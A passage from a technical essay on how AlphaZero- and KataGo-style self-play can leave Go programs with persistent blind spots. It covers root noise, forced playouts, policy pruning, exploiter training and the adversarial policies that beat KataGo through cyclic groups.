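Search in these programs does not always improve on the policy, although people often claim it does. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, describes its search as suggesting "a strictly better action every single move", and Jang uses similar words while explaining the training method. But when the host asks whether the search is guaranteed to beat the policy, Jang answers that this is a heuristic. He explains that the search can be worse if it has few playouts or if the value estimates are bad, as in a program that resigns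 its lost games early and so forgets how to judge late positions. The guarantee holds only as the number of playouts goes to infinity.

That concession fits the ideal model, in which every move with a positive prior eventually gets playouts. It also shows why "strictly better" is too strong for a search of 800 playouts. If the policy already prefers the best move, search can't strictly improve it. In the example with A, B and C, further rounds would raise the average to 0.55 and no higher, so a policy can improve in every round and still end up 0.25 below the best available value.

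How much this matters for overall strength depends on the number of playouts per move. Danihelka and colleagues trained MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, on a 9 × 9 Go board, and it failed to learn with 16 or fewer playouts. With 400 playouts on the full board, it performed excellently. The researchers also used Gumbel sampling to design a search that they can prove brings improvement on average, and it did as well as MuZero in that setting. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls such a proof unusual among variants of tree search, which people often use mainly as heuristics.

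Grill and colleagues found a similar pattern on Ms. Pac-Man, a video game with at most 18 actions. They trained a scaled-down MuZero on the ideal policy instead of the visit shares. With 5 playouts per decision, this change to the training target accounted for most of their gain. With 50, it made no noticeable difference, though sampling from the ideal policy inside the search still helped. Rounding therefore does little harm to average scores once there are several playouts for each action. But AlphaZero had only about two for each legal move on an empty Go board. Average scores are also a poor way to find a blind spot that makes a program lose one game in thousands.

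Oren and colleagues also derive a new update for uncertain evaluations and prove that, in a dynamic-programming setting, it is enough to reach the optimal policy. In experiments, the update improved aggregate performance, including that of a Gumbel version of AlphaZero on 9 × 9 Go and chess. But they derive it by treating evaluation errors as unbiased noise, independent across positions and moves. In a blind spot, an underrated move's evaluation is always too low, and an untried move has no evaluation at all. The result makes the general method more credible but doesn't settle whether AlphaZero's loop can get stuck.

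Another of their theorems shows that when an update can change the policy only within a limited set of positions, the best possible update amounts to solving a smaller game restricted to that set. If play can leave the set, a planner that stops at its edge must rely on value estimates for whatever happens outside. A search with a tree of 800 positions relies on the network for these estimates, so it inherits the network's misjudgements at the edge of the tree, however well it solves the game inside.

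### What the fixed-point model leaves out

The model covers a single position in isolation, with fixed values, whereas value estimates keep changing during training. A drop in A's estimate can widen the search and so let the program escape the trap, but a better evaluation of the position after C helps only if C gets a playout.

Training also mixes targets from many rounds. KataGo draws its samples evenly from a moving window of recent data, which grew from 250,000 samples to about 22 million during Wu's main run. Averaging old and new targets does not move the fixed points, because at a fixed point every round produces the same target. But it slows the approach to them and preserves the effect of a lucky search for a while. A single target of 0.04 for C, averaged with 30 zeros, is about 0.0013, just enough for the next search of 800 playouts to try the move.

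The largest omission is that one set of weights serves every position. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, analyse what happens when shared weights meet a learner that produces its own training data. Their smallest example has two situations with two actions each, and in each situation one action earns a reward of 1 and the other earns nothing. The learner samples actions from its own policy and reinforces those that pay. J₁ and J₂ are its probabilities of acting correctly in the two situations. With one parameter shared between the situations, learning follows

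dJ₁/dt = 2 J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁) J₂(1 − J₂),

and the same with J₁ and J₂ exchanged. The negative term is the interference. While the learner improves quickly in one situation, it can stagnate or get worse in the other.

The system has four fixed points. The one where the learner succeeds in both situations is stable, and the one where it fails in both is unstable. The other two, where the learner has mastered one situation and always fails in the other, are saddle points, which attract from some directions and repel in others. Learning slows drastically near a saddle point, because a learner that almost never picks the right action almost never sees its reward. In simulations that started from poor performance, 20% of runs crossed a plateau where progress fell to a hundred-thousandth or less per unit of training time. With eight situations there were several plateaus, each taking exponentially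 longer to leave than the one before.

Schaul and colleagues then removed each ingredient in turn. Giving each situation its own parameters ends the interference. The saddle points remain, but fewer runs come near them, so plateaus become rare. Only breaking the dependence on the learner's own behaviour removes both saddle points and plateaus. This can be done by having the learner act at random or by training it directly on the correct answers. With training on the correct answers, the only fixed point is success in both situations.

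When the search has found the good move, AlphaZero's policy training resembles the case with correct answers, because a large target raises the prior however small it was. When the prior is below the edge, AlphaZero does worse than the sampling learner. The sampling learner tries an action with probability 0.001 about once in a thousand attempts, so it eventually leaves the saddle. A search that always takes the highest PUCT score never tries the move while its prior is below the edge, and training on the resulting zero lowers the prior further, so the saddle becomes a stable fixed point. Grill and colleagues also attribute the problem of unsampled actions to deterministic selection.

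Shared weights can also bring a neglected move back into the search, because updates made for other positions shift the logits in this one, and those shifts can be large. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues found that a handful of learning updates can change the preferred action in a large fraction of situations. They studied programs that learn action values, typically on Atari video games, so their rates do not carry over directly to a policy network trained on visit shares. In Go, for a move with a prior of 0.0002 to re-enter a search of 800 playouts, with no deduction and no noise, its prior must grow about sixfold. This means its logit must rise by 1.8 relative to the others, and the increase must be present when the position comes up as a root.

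## How often does exploration during training rescue a neglected move?

Self-play programs use several methods to make the search try moves to which the network gives a low prior. These methods help a good move only if they change its policy target. For that to happen, the search must give the move playouts, and the program must still count those playouts when it writes its training data. In the three-move example, the best move, C, has a prior of 0.001, and a plain search of 800 playouts never tries it.

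### Noise at the root

Before a training search, AlphaZero and KataGo mix random noise into the priors at the root. Wu gives KataGo's mix as

P(a) = 0.75 · P_raw(a) + 0.25 · η(a),

where P_raw is the network's own prior and η is a draw from a Dirichlet distribution, which divides a total of 1 at random among the legal moves. A parameter α controls how evenly. On an empty 19 × 19 board KataGo uses AlphaZero's value of 0.03, and it raises α in proportion as the number of legal moves falls. With α this small the division is extremely uneven. The average share on an empty board is about 0.0028, but half of all shares are below about 5 × 10⁻¹², because a few moves take nearly everything.

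Suppose the example occurs on an almost empty Go board, where the other 359 legal moves are bad and have negligible priors. As before, an untried move starts at the root's average value, so it gets a first playout within 800 playouts if its prior exceeds about 1/800, or 0.00125. The mix keeps three quarters of C's own prior, which is 0.00075. The noise must supply the other 0.0005, so η(C) must exceed 0.002. One move's share of a Dirichlet draw follows a beta distribution, here with parameters 0.03 and 10.8, and exceeds 0.002 with a probability of 9.6%. C therefore gets a first playout in about one search in ten.

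A second playout is much rarer if the network misjudges the position after C and returns 0.40. Half of C's bonus must then make up the gap of about 0.187 between 0.40 and the best move's score at the end of the search, about 0.587. That requires a prior of at least 2 × 0.187 / (1.1 × √800), or 0.012, and so a noise share above 0.045. This happens in 1.8% of searches, or about one in 55.

| C's prior before noise | First playout | Second playout, if the first returns 0.40 |
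|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.0002 | 7.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.000001 | 7.1% | 1.7% |

These figures are approximate, because the noise also gives about 25 of the bad moves a playout in each search, which slightly lowers the root's average. C's own prior matters surprisingly little. Without noise, a prior of one in a million would keep C out of any practical search. With noise, a prior that low only reduces the chance of a first playout from 9.6% to 7.1%. The trap described in the previous section is much weaker at the root than the noiseless model implies, because each search has a small, nearly constant chance of giving C a playout, however low its prior.

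Whether C benefits from that chance depends on how the network evaluates it. If the network correctly returns 0.80, the search gives C nearly all the remaining playouts. In half of the searches that try C, it gets its first playout before about playout 270, which leaves it with a target of two thirds or more. Averaged over all searches, including the nine in ten that never try it, C's target is about 0.055, more than fifty times its prior. A network that learned this target would need no noise to find C in the next search. Thirty searches of the position give C a 95% chance of at least one playout. An opening position will come up as a root that often, but a position from the middle of a game may never recur, in which case its correction has to come from similar positions.

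If the network keeps returning 0.40, C gets an average of about 0.14 playouts per search, which makes its average target about 0.0002. AlphaZero's noise would keep C's prior from vanishing but would not reverse its decline.

Dirichlet noise mostly boosts a few random moves, whereas uniform noise would give every legal move an equal share. With uniform noise, C's prior would be 0.00144, just enough for a first playout in every 800-playout search. C would never get a second playout after a poor evaluation, and a move with a raw prior of 0.0002 would never get any. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) nevertheless prefers uniform noise, arguing that Dirichlet noise generally promotes a few unpromising moves, since most moves are unpromising.

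Noise also needs a long search to separate good random draws from bad ones. *BRExIt* (2022), a study of opponent modelling in expert iteration, used only 50 playouts per move in its main settings and turned the noise off because it would have randomised the policy target too much. The study notes that in searches of many hundreds of playouts, evaluations from further down the tree eventually outweigh the noise. For C, this is welcome if the evaluations are right, but it removes the good move if they are wrong. *Impartial Games* (2022), which trained AlphaZero-style programs on the game of Nim, calls root noise indispensable for stopping the search from concentrating on moves with high but mistaken priors, yet also describes the search as fundamentally misguided when the best move's prior is low.

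Rules that shorten the search make the noise less likely to rescue a neglected move. Sandmann and colleagues explain that Leela Chess Zero's self-play searches stop when further visits barely change the distribution of visits at the root. In a position with one dominant favourite, the distribution can settle long before a neglected move is visited. If C's search stopped after 300 playouts, its chance of a first playout would fall from 9.6% to about 5%. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* offers some evidence that saving playouts in this way can hurt learning in general. It describes a chess program trained to predict how much search each position needed, which gave almost 9% of positions an eighth of the normal budget. The resulting targets agreed better with deep searches than targets from an even allocation of about the same amount of computation would have, but the program trailed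 comparable runs by roughly 60 to 100 Elo points. The study suggests that many of the short searches added little to what the network had already learned.

### A reply missed deeper in the tree

Suppose C is good only because of a follow-up, D, that the same player can make after the opponent's reply. The network overlooks D, so it gives D a prior of 0.001 and rates C at 0.40. Noise at the root may still give C a few playouts. But KataGo and AlphaZero add noise only at the root, so when a playout reaches the position where D is available, the search uses the network's own priors. KataGo's first-play deduction also applies there. As a result, with alternatives like those in the original example, the search might not try D until about 35,000 playouts had passed through that position, and an 800-playout search sends only a handful there.

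Noise can help D only after the game reaches the position where D can be played, so the program must first play C. It seldom will, because C looks bad without D. A blind spot two moves down can therefore persist, even though noise would probably expose it within a few dozen searches if it were at the root.

*Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* argues for noise at every level of the tree. A random playout at the root only takes up time, but the value of a deeper one also enters the average of every move above it. The paper therefore proposes starting separate exploratory trajectories at random, with a small fixed probability, and keeping them disconnected from the normal ones. If such a trajectory found D, the search could correct C's value and thus C's policy target. D's prior would still get no target, because programs record targets only at the root.

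KataGo also makes some moves that its search would not choose. In 2.5% of positions, the program branches the game to try an alternative move. It draws this move from the network's policy in 70% of cases, from a flattened version of that policy in 25%, and uniformly from all moves in the remaining 5%. It then runs a full search of the new position and records a policy target, along with the search's estimated winning chance as the value target. Wu included this so that a small share of the data would cover how to answer moves that a full search might not play.

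KataGo would branch to C at best about once in every 5,800 occurrences of the position. The branch would train the policy for positions after C but leave the policy target for C itself unchanged. It could improve the network's evaluation of C, and noise could later raise C's prior as a result. Wu thought that this and KataGo's other ways of varying its games very likely had only a limited effect on overall strength. He used them mainly to make the program better at analysing amateur games, which contain moves that strong players would never make.

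### Forced playouts

Wu added forced playouts to counter the poor first evaluations described earlier. KataGo guarantees every root move that has received at least one playout a minimum of

n_forced(a) = √(k · P(a) · N), with k = 2,

where P(a) is the prior with the noise included. Whenever a tried move has fewer playouts than this, the search treats its PUCT score as infinite and visits it next.

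The formula works surprisingly well for neglected moves. C gets its first playout when P(C) · N reaches about 1. The guaranteed minimum is then √2, or about 1.4, so C immediately gets a second. In the misjudged case, forced playouts therefore raise the chance of a second playout from about one search in 55 to about one in ten, the same as the chance of a first. C gets a third playout when P(C) · N passes 2. Among searches that try C, the median noise share is 0.012. This gives C a mixed prior of 0.00375 and a minimum of √6, or about 2.4, after 800 playouts, so C gets three playouts.

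Three forced playouts are enough if the first evaluation was an isolated mistake. Suppose the first playout returns 0.40 and the second, which goes one move deeper, returns 0.80. C's average is then 0.60, above A's score of about 0.58, so the ordinary rule keeps exploring C without forcing. If all three return 0.40, the search abandons C. Three playouts would also almost certainly miss D in the earlier example, because the forced minimum applies only to moves at the root.

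The minimum grows with the square root of N, so its share of the search shrinks towards zero as the search gets longer. This limits the number of playouts used on bad moves, but it also limits how much forcing can help a move that looks bad for many playouts before its merits appear. Even with a noise share of 0.1, which is far out in the tail of the distribution, C would be guaranteed only seven playouts in 800.

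### Policy target pruning

Most moves that noise brings into the search are bad. If KataGo used raw visit shares as its training targets, the network would learn to predict the playouts that noise and forcing had wasted. KataGo therefore prunes the visit counts before it records a target.

The program first finds the move with the most playouts. It then subtracts up to n_forced playouts from each other move, holding the value estimates constant and stopping before that move's PUCT score would reach the leading move's. It removes any move that this reduces to a single playout, then rescales the remaining counts to sum to 1 to get the policy target.

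In the search where C received three playouts, all at 0.40, C's PUCT score would be only 0.40 + 1.1 × 0.00375 × √800, or about 0.52, even if all three were subtracted. That is below A's 0.58, so the program can subtract the full 2.4 playouts. At most one is left, and the last rule removes it, so C's target is zero. If the three playouts had averaged 0.80, C's score would already exceed A's, and pruning would remove nothing.

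The procedure lets Wu explore more at the root without teaching the network to recommend the exploratory moves. In his pictures of two small networks' policies, the network trained with pruning puts much less probability on bad moves near the edges of the board than the other does.

Pruning harms good moves whose value the search has not yet discovered. Without pruning or forcing, a persistently misjudged C would keep an average target of about 0.0002. With pruning, its target is zero in nearly every search, and its prior can go on falling. This does little further harm at the root during training, because the noise reaches a move with a prior of one in a million almost as often as one with a prior of 0.0002. It does more harm where there is no noise, which includes every position below the root and every position in normal play. There, halving a move's prior still means the search takes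 much longer to try it.

To measure what the two devices contribute, Wu trained a version of KataGo without either for about two days. With the same amount of self-play computation, it reached an Elo rating of 1,276, against 1,329 for the full version, and it needed about 1.25 times as much training as the full version to reach 1,276. Of the six components he removed in turn, this pair gave the smallest gain. The gain appeared mostly later in the runs, and he suspected it would have kept growing. Since he removed forcing and pruning together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Both versions also kept the root noise, and he measured average playing strength, not how many neglected moves either device recovered.

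### Training more on positions where the search disagrees

Even when a search finds a neglected move, the many searches that missed it dilute its effect on training. KataGo and several later programs therefore sample positions more often when the search substantially changed the network's policy. They usually measure this change by the KL divergence of the policy target from the prior, often called policy surprise. In a post for Jane Street, the trading firm where he worked, Wu called overweighting such positions "a mild improvement for training".

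*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* describes a program that draws 70% of its training positions in proportion to policy surprise, capped at 2.0, and the other 30% uniformly. The weighting affects only how often a position is drawn, and every drawn position counts equally in the loss.

The original search never tried C, so its surprise is only 0.022, which comes from small changes to A and B. If noise leads a search to C and C gets two thirds of the playouts, the surprise is about 4, which the cap reduces to 2. If the average surprise over all stored positions were 0.1, the program would draw the successful search about 14 times as often as under uniform sampling, and the unsuccessful one, which gives C a target of zero, less than half as often. If one search in ten succeeds, this raises C's average target across the training draws from about 0.055 to roughly 0.4.

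Drawing high-surprise searches more often strengthens a correction that already exists. A search that never tried C provides no evidence for C, however often the program trains on it. If such a search has high surprise for another reason, such as a large shift from A to B, drawing it more often speeds C's decline, because its target for C is zero. High surprise can also come from a noisy search or an outdated target, which is why the chess program keeps its uniform draws. The study measured no separate gain in strength from the weighting.

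In a post for Jane Street, Wu describes training KataGo on a famously hard Go problem, mostly with games that started from positions he supplied. He leaves open whether a program that started only from the problem's first position "would explore enough to avoid getting stuck".

### Gumbel sampling

Danihelka and colleagues' method replaces the root noise with a random choice of which moves to examine. According to *MiniZero* (2023), the program adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's logit and keeps the k moves with the highest totals. It then divides the playouts among them in rounds, discarding the weaker moves as it goes. A and B can fill only two of the k places, so C competes only with minor moves for the rest, although an unfavourable early evaluation can still eliminate it. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) warns that the method's policy targets, which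 come from value estimates, can put a large probability on unvisited moves. Because this is dangerous in games where one bad move loses, the paper lets the program play only moves that the search has visited.

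## Why does playing against itself not expose the error?

Root noise and forced playouts change what the search examines. Game results can also expose the network's errors, because the rules decide who wins regardless of what the network predicted. But a result also depends on how both players continue, and in self-play the same network guides both.

### What a game result measures

*Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* describes AlphaZero's value output as an estimate of the expected result under the program's current policy. That expected result can be far from the result under best play. Suppose White can enter a position, X, in which Black has a forced win. Under best play, X is worth −1 to White, but Black plays the refutation in only one game out of 1,000, and White wins the other 999. White's average result is (999 − 1) / 1,000, or 0.998.

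Training moves the value output towards that average, where the squared error is smallest. At 0.998, the one loss pulls the output down in proportion to 1.998, and the 999 wins each push it up in proportion to 0.002, for the same total of 1.998. More games of the same kind would only bring the output closer to this wrong value.

White's search uses this number to compare X with other moves. If the best alternative is worth 0.55, like move A in the earlier example, X looks better by almost 0.45. The search therefore gives most of its playouts to a move that loses by force, and the policy target trains the network to play that move more often. X's average would fall below 0.55 only if Black played the refutation in more than 22.5% of the games.

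Black's search uses the same network as White's. If the network also evaluates the positions along the refutation as lost for Black, the search gives them few playouts, the refutation's policy target stays low, and White keeps winning. The policy error therefore leads to game results that sustain the value error, and the value error stops the search from correcting the policy.

### Positions that seldom occur

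A shared error also affects which positions enter the training data. White's search steers towards X, but the network rates X at −0.998 for Black, so Black avoids it whenever it has a better move. Two copies of the program will therefore rarely reach X from an even position. An outside opponent who knew the refutation would willingly play into X.

AlphaZero narrows the data further by starting every game from the initial position and drawing its moves at random only near the start. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* compared AlphaZero with variants that also start games from positions in earlier games or searches. In the Connect Four experiments, the trend in the number of distinct positions AlphaZero visited at each depth changed abruptly at the tenth move, where the random choice ended. In 9 × 9 Go, AlphaZero's value output had a mean squared error of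 0.244 on positions from its search trees, compared with 0.165 to 0.179 for the variants.

The variants also finished about twice as many games per learning step, so the wider range of positions may not account for the whole difference. The study measured error against the results of each program's own games, and by that measure an output of 0.998 for X would have an error of only 0.004.

KataGo records fewer positions from games that look decided. Wu has it play every game to the end, but once the losing side's estimated winning chance has been below 5% for five turns in a row, it shortens its searches and keeps only some of the positions for training. At Black's winning chance in X, 0.1%, it would keep about 12% of them. AlphaZero and ELF OpenGo resign such games, so Black might resign before the refutation could occur. Programs that resign need to monitor how often they do so wrongly.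 But if they check by playing some of those games out, Black would still win only one in 1,000, and the resignations would look justified.

### What a match can detect

KataGo's gating match, in which a new network must win at least 100 of 200 games against the current one, can't reveal an error that both networks share. Wu turns off root noise, forced playouts and branching for these games so that both networks play at full strength. This also removes most of the accidents that might lead Black to the refutation. Even if X came up in all 200 games and Black found the refutation at the usual rate, the chance of never seeing the refutation would be 82%. If it did occur, it would be as likely to help one network as the other.

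The match is also a poor test of whether a new network has fixed the flaw. A new network exactly as strong as the old one would have about a 53% chance of passing. If it had learned the refutation, and this won it one extra game in 200 on average, its chance would rise to about 58%. Ratings based on games among successive versions have the same weakness, since a flaw they all share doesn't affect who beats whom. David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, described a related problem. Each major version of AlphaGo beat its predecessor even after giving it a three-stone handicap, but he warned against applying this result to games with humans, because self-play makes AlphaGo especially good at beating weaker versions of itself.

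### The case for self-correction

Silver nevertheless argues that self-play is the right way to remove errors. In a Reddit Q&A after the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, he said that AlphaGo had "delusions" before the match with Lee Sedol. In some games it would systematically evaluate the board wrongly, and this could last for many moves. His team was tempted to add more Go knowledge, but had the most success with less of it and more reinforcement learning, which he said finally erased the problem.

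In the AI Podcast episode *AlphaZero and Self Play*, David Silver of DeepMind explains how self-play can correct a program's errors. If the program rates a position as winning but plays it out and loses, it has found an error it can correct. Self-play also rewards finding such errors, because whichever side exploits one wins the game. Since the same network plays both colours, one discovery can improve both attack and defence.

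Tree search strengthens the argument. In the same Reddit discussion as Silver, Thomas Anthony of the expert iteration team explained that a learner without search may come to aim for a position only because its opponent plays it badly, and learn later that the position was never good. A tree search that heads for the position also examines the opponent's replies, so it can find the better defence before the network learns to aim for that position. Anthony's program trained stably even without root noise, and even when his team rebuilt the training data from scratch in every round.

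Through self-play, the network can learn even a long refutation by working backwards from the end. Suppose Black needs ten correct moves in a row to win from X and has an even chance of playing each one. Black will succeed in one game out of 1,024. But after nine correct moves, the win is one move away, and the search can easily find it. Once the network has learned the last move, Black wins one game in 512, and the search can use the corrected value to find the move before it. Each further step doubles the rate until Black always wins and the value of X reaches −1.

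The best evidence that self-play corrects errors is a test Silver describes in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM. The trained AlphaZero correctly judged all 100 positions in a set his team had that showed AlphaGo's delusions. When the team repeated the training from new random weights, the program fixed the same delusions in roughly the same order. So self-play can remove persistent errors, including some that survived in a program strong enough to challenge a champion.

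But the team could include only delusions that it had noticed, so a perfect score is weak evidence about errors that nobody had exposed. AlphaZero also differed from the early AlphaGo in more than the amount of self-play, and Silver says on the podcast that some of the old errors came from the human games and from the search algorithm. The regular order of the corrections may even be a cause for concern, because if the game and the algorithm largely determine which errors disappear first, the ones left at the end could be much the same in every run.

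Silver accepts that correcting one error can lead to another. He says self-improvement is certain to reach the best possible play if the program can store every position in a large table, but Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ positions, too many to store. Even with such a table, the program would have to keep visiting every relevant position. He predicts that AlphaZero with more computation would beat the existing version by 100 games to 0, and that a later version would beat that one by the same score. Those results would be evidence of great progress, but all the versions could still share a blind spot.

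### When the correction arrives

Self-play corrects an error only if the policy leads the program to search the moves that exploit it, and the search or the rest of the game shows that those moves work. Anthony's argument assumes that the search explores "all plausible moves", and in AlphaZero which moves count as plausible depends mainly on the prior. He also said his team had considered a uniform prior at the root to avoid possible local minima in the policy. Silver likewise said that the right kind of exploration was important to keep training from getting stuck in local optima.

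The ten-move refutation meets this condition because Black plays each correct move half the time. But learning can start only when a game reaches the position before the last move, which happens in one of every 512 games that pass through X. If X occurs in one game out of 10,000, KataGo's main run of 4.2 million games would contain it about 420 times and would reach the decisive position less than once on average. If Black played each correct move only a tenth of the time, reaching the decisive position once would take a billion games through X. Training on similar positions could speed this up considerably, but only if the program generalizes from them correctly.

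The length of the refutation therefore matters as much as how well hidden it is. If a single neglected move refutes X and the network correctly evaluates the result, root noise should expose the error soon after X starts to appear in games. The error can survive far more training if the refutation is a long sequence that looks useless until its end.

### Training an opponent to find the error

A more direct test is to hold the program fixed and train a second program to beat it. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, used this approach to estimate how badly a policy does against its worst-case opponent. If vᵢ* is what player i gets when both sides play perfectly, and vᵢ(π, b) is what i gets by following policy π against the opponent b that is best at beating it, exploitability is the average of

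vᵢ* − vᵢ(π, b)

over the two players. Computing b exactly would require going through the whole game tree. Timbers and colleagues approximate it with an AlphaZero-style search and a new network, which learns only from games against the fixed program.

Their results from Leduc poker, a very small poker game, illustrate how little an ordinary match may reveal. A nearly perfect player won an average of 0.72 per game against a program trained by a standard reinforcement learning method, while the best possible opponent would have won about 2.39. The nearly perfect player missed about 70% of that maximum because it protects itself against every opponent and doesn't try to exploit a particular one. The trained exploiter won about 93% of that maximum.

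In Go, exact exploitability is less informative. A strong program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns, because the worst-case opponent beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring how much training an opponent needs to exploit the program.

The researchers trained their own AlphaZero for Go, and its policy network alone won every game against two older programs, Pachi and GNU Go. The exploiter learned to beat it reliably no matter how many playouts it used, although more playouts made the exploit much slower to find. The exploiter waited until the board was almost full, and then both players passed, which ended the game. The computer's scoring left dead stones on the board and gave the exploiter the win. Human players would have removed those stones and counted a win for AlphaZero.

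AlphaZero's network gave passing a very low prior, so passes did not appear in its search until the very end of the game. When they did, the value output wrongly predicted a certain win. In one case a longer search reduced the estimate to 0.23, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1, but by then the search had visited passing so many times that AlphaZero chose it anyway. Timbers and colleagues' best guess is that such boards came up only at the very start of self-play, and that AlphaZero later lost what it had learned from them. If they are right, a low prior, a wrong value and a lack of training positions all contributed to the failure. However, the example depends on a peculiarity of scoring, and they did not retrain the program to test their explanation.

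The exploiter could find what self-play had missed because its network started with random weights and did not inherit AlphaZero's priors and values. Its value output learned how positions turn out against this particular opponent. In the example with X, an exploiter playing Black would not start from a learned estimate of −0.998, so it would have no reason to avoid the position.

An exploiter that fails is weaker evidence than one that succeeds. In chess, the method beat a version of AlphaZero saved after 50,000 training steps but not the versions from 100,000 steps or later. Timbers and colleagues think the exploiter never found a first win against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Those versions may still have had weaknesses. The computing required also limits how often developers can run such tests, as these experiments used 68 of Google's TPU chips for a day. Researchers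 who later attacked KataGo also trained an opponent against a fixed program.

### Varied opponents

Timbers and colleagues propose also using their exploiter during training, in a setup like that of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar trained in a league that included past versions of the main players and exploiters trained to beat them. Playing against past versions helps a program keep its ability to counter earlier strategies, but it would not help with X if none of those versions had ever played the refutation.

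An exploiter that had learned the refutation could change the result quickly. If it played Black in a quarter of the games that reached X and always won, White's average would fall from 0.998 to about 0.5, below the alternative's 0.55. White's search would start avoiding X. Black's search would rate X higher and enter it more often, giving the main network more chances to learn the refutation.

Another option is to train several strong players that play differently. *Diversifying AI* (2023) does this for chess with a team of AlphaZero players and tests whether the team can solve more puzzles than a single player, using positions that humans can solve but that are hard for computers. The players castle on different sides, build different pawn structures and prefer different moves in common openings. This variety makes it more likely that a move one player neglects will have a reasonable prior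 in another. The team still needs a way to recognise which member is right, and if they all misjudge the position after the move, their agreement will make the error look correct.

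## Which blind spots have been found in Go programs, and did this loop cause them?

Researchers have found errors in KataGo by training opponents against a fixed copy of it, forcing its search to examine moves it would otherwise skip, and comparing its choices with exact solutions. Finding out why the program makes these errors is harder, because at least four causes, alone or together, could produce the same bad move, and each should need a different fix.

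| Cause | What should correct the error | What should not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A neglected move | Making the search try the move | More searches that never reach it |
| Rarely reached positions | Ordinary training on such positions | More games of the usual kind |
| A wrong evaluation that generalises badly | Many varied examples of the exception | A few playouts through the right move |
| A limit of the network | A different network, or a hand-coded input | More examples with correct answers |

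### Cyclic groups

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against the strongest KataGo network then available. Each adversary started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search predicted KataGo's replies with KataGo's own network instead of assuming that KataGo would play like the adversary. Training began against early KataGo networks without search and moved to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

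The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, ending the game while it was ahead on points. After 20.4 days of training on one V100 graphics processor, 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo, it won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network passed and lost 247 times. After its last move it predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when it was one move from losing by 86. The adversary's network, which has a similar design, typically predicted the score to within about two points. A network can therefore learn to evaluate these positions, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's failed because it had encountered nothing like them in self-play. A search of 32 playouts stopped the attack.

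Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against early passing and trained a second adversary against it, with KataGo searching up to 131,072 playouts per move. Training this adversary took 2,223 processor-days, about 14% of the processor time used to train KataGo. The adversary also beat KataGo without the passing rule.

| KataGo's playouts per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
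| None (network alone) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 playouts. The last row rests on only 50 games, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly 58% to 84%, is still entirely above 50%. The adversary itself plays at a novice's level, ranking at about 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games on a public server. Its games against KataGo tend to end with large margins. Of the eight games at 10 million playouts shown on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5.

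The adversary wins by capturing one very large group. It first places a few stones that look dead, and KataGo surrounds them with a chain of stones that closes into a loop. The adversary then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could save the loop with moves that a beginner would find, often by capturing the stones inside it. But its estimate of its winning chance stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. One member of the team, an expert player, learned the method from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games without computer help.

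Simply failing to try a saving move can't explain this. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million playouts, each from the last point where it could still have won, and had KataGo search them with 1 billion playouts. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five. By the formulas given earlier, a search that long would try any move with a prior above about six in a million, even with the full first-play deduction of 0.2.

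Neglect of moves deeper in the search tree is harder to rule out. In games won against KataGo with 10 million playouts, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance, compared with 6.4 moves in games against a smaller search. If three moves in a row are necessary, and the search gives each one only a thousandth of the playouts that reach the position before it, only one playout in a billion follows all three. Larger searches helped in easier cases. In ten positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 playouts, it found a winning move in eight with 500,000.

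There is also direct evidence that the evaluation is wrong before any search begins. Wang and colleagues changed one or two stones in each position to break the loop without changing the best move, the safety of any group or which side was ahead. Many KataGo networks evaluated the two versions very differently. The difference was strong in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. Later training on cyclic positions altered the same channels, which suggests that they are involved in the error, though it may start in earlier layers.

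Wu suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing information along its stones and can't detect when that information has gone all the way round a loop. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. This would be a fault in the method the network had learned, and convolutional networks might be especially prone to it because they process information locally.

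Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested that possibility by training a transformer on its own self-play. With 512 playouts, the transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the original adversary, which hadn't trained against it. An adversary with further training against the transformer won 78% of games, even when the transformer used 65,536 playouts. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the error. Other limits of the network could still matter, since a much deeper transformer might do better and this one had only 563 processor-days of training. Tseng and colleagues suggest self-play as a likely remaining cause, because an opponent that reasons identically may discourage exploration and leave a program in a local equilibrium. They inferred this by elimination and did not test it.

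Wu's later explanation fits the evidence better than neglect alone. Fights between large groups vary enormously, and self-play covers the ordinary ones reasonably well. On this account, the network misjudges cyclic groups mainly because they are rare in self-play and what it learns from other fights does not transfer to them well enough. An adversary needs to exploit only one of the many resulting gaps.

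The loop between search and training could still help preserve the error. If both sides in self-play evaluate a loop of stones as safe, neither is likely to attack or defend it, and most games that contain one will end with it intact. Those results then reinforce the evaluation. This mechanism, described for position X in the previous section, depends more on the value output than on a low prior for any single move.

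### The gift error

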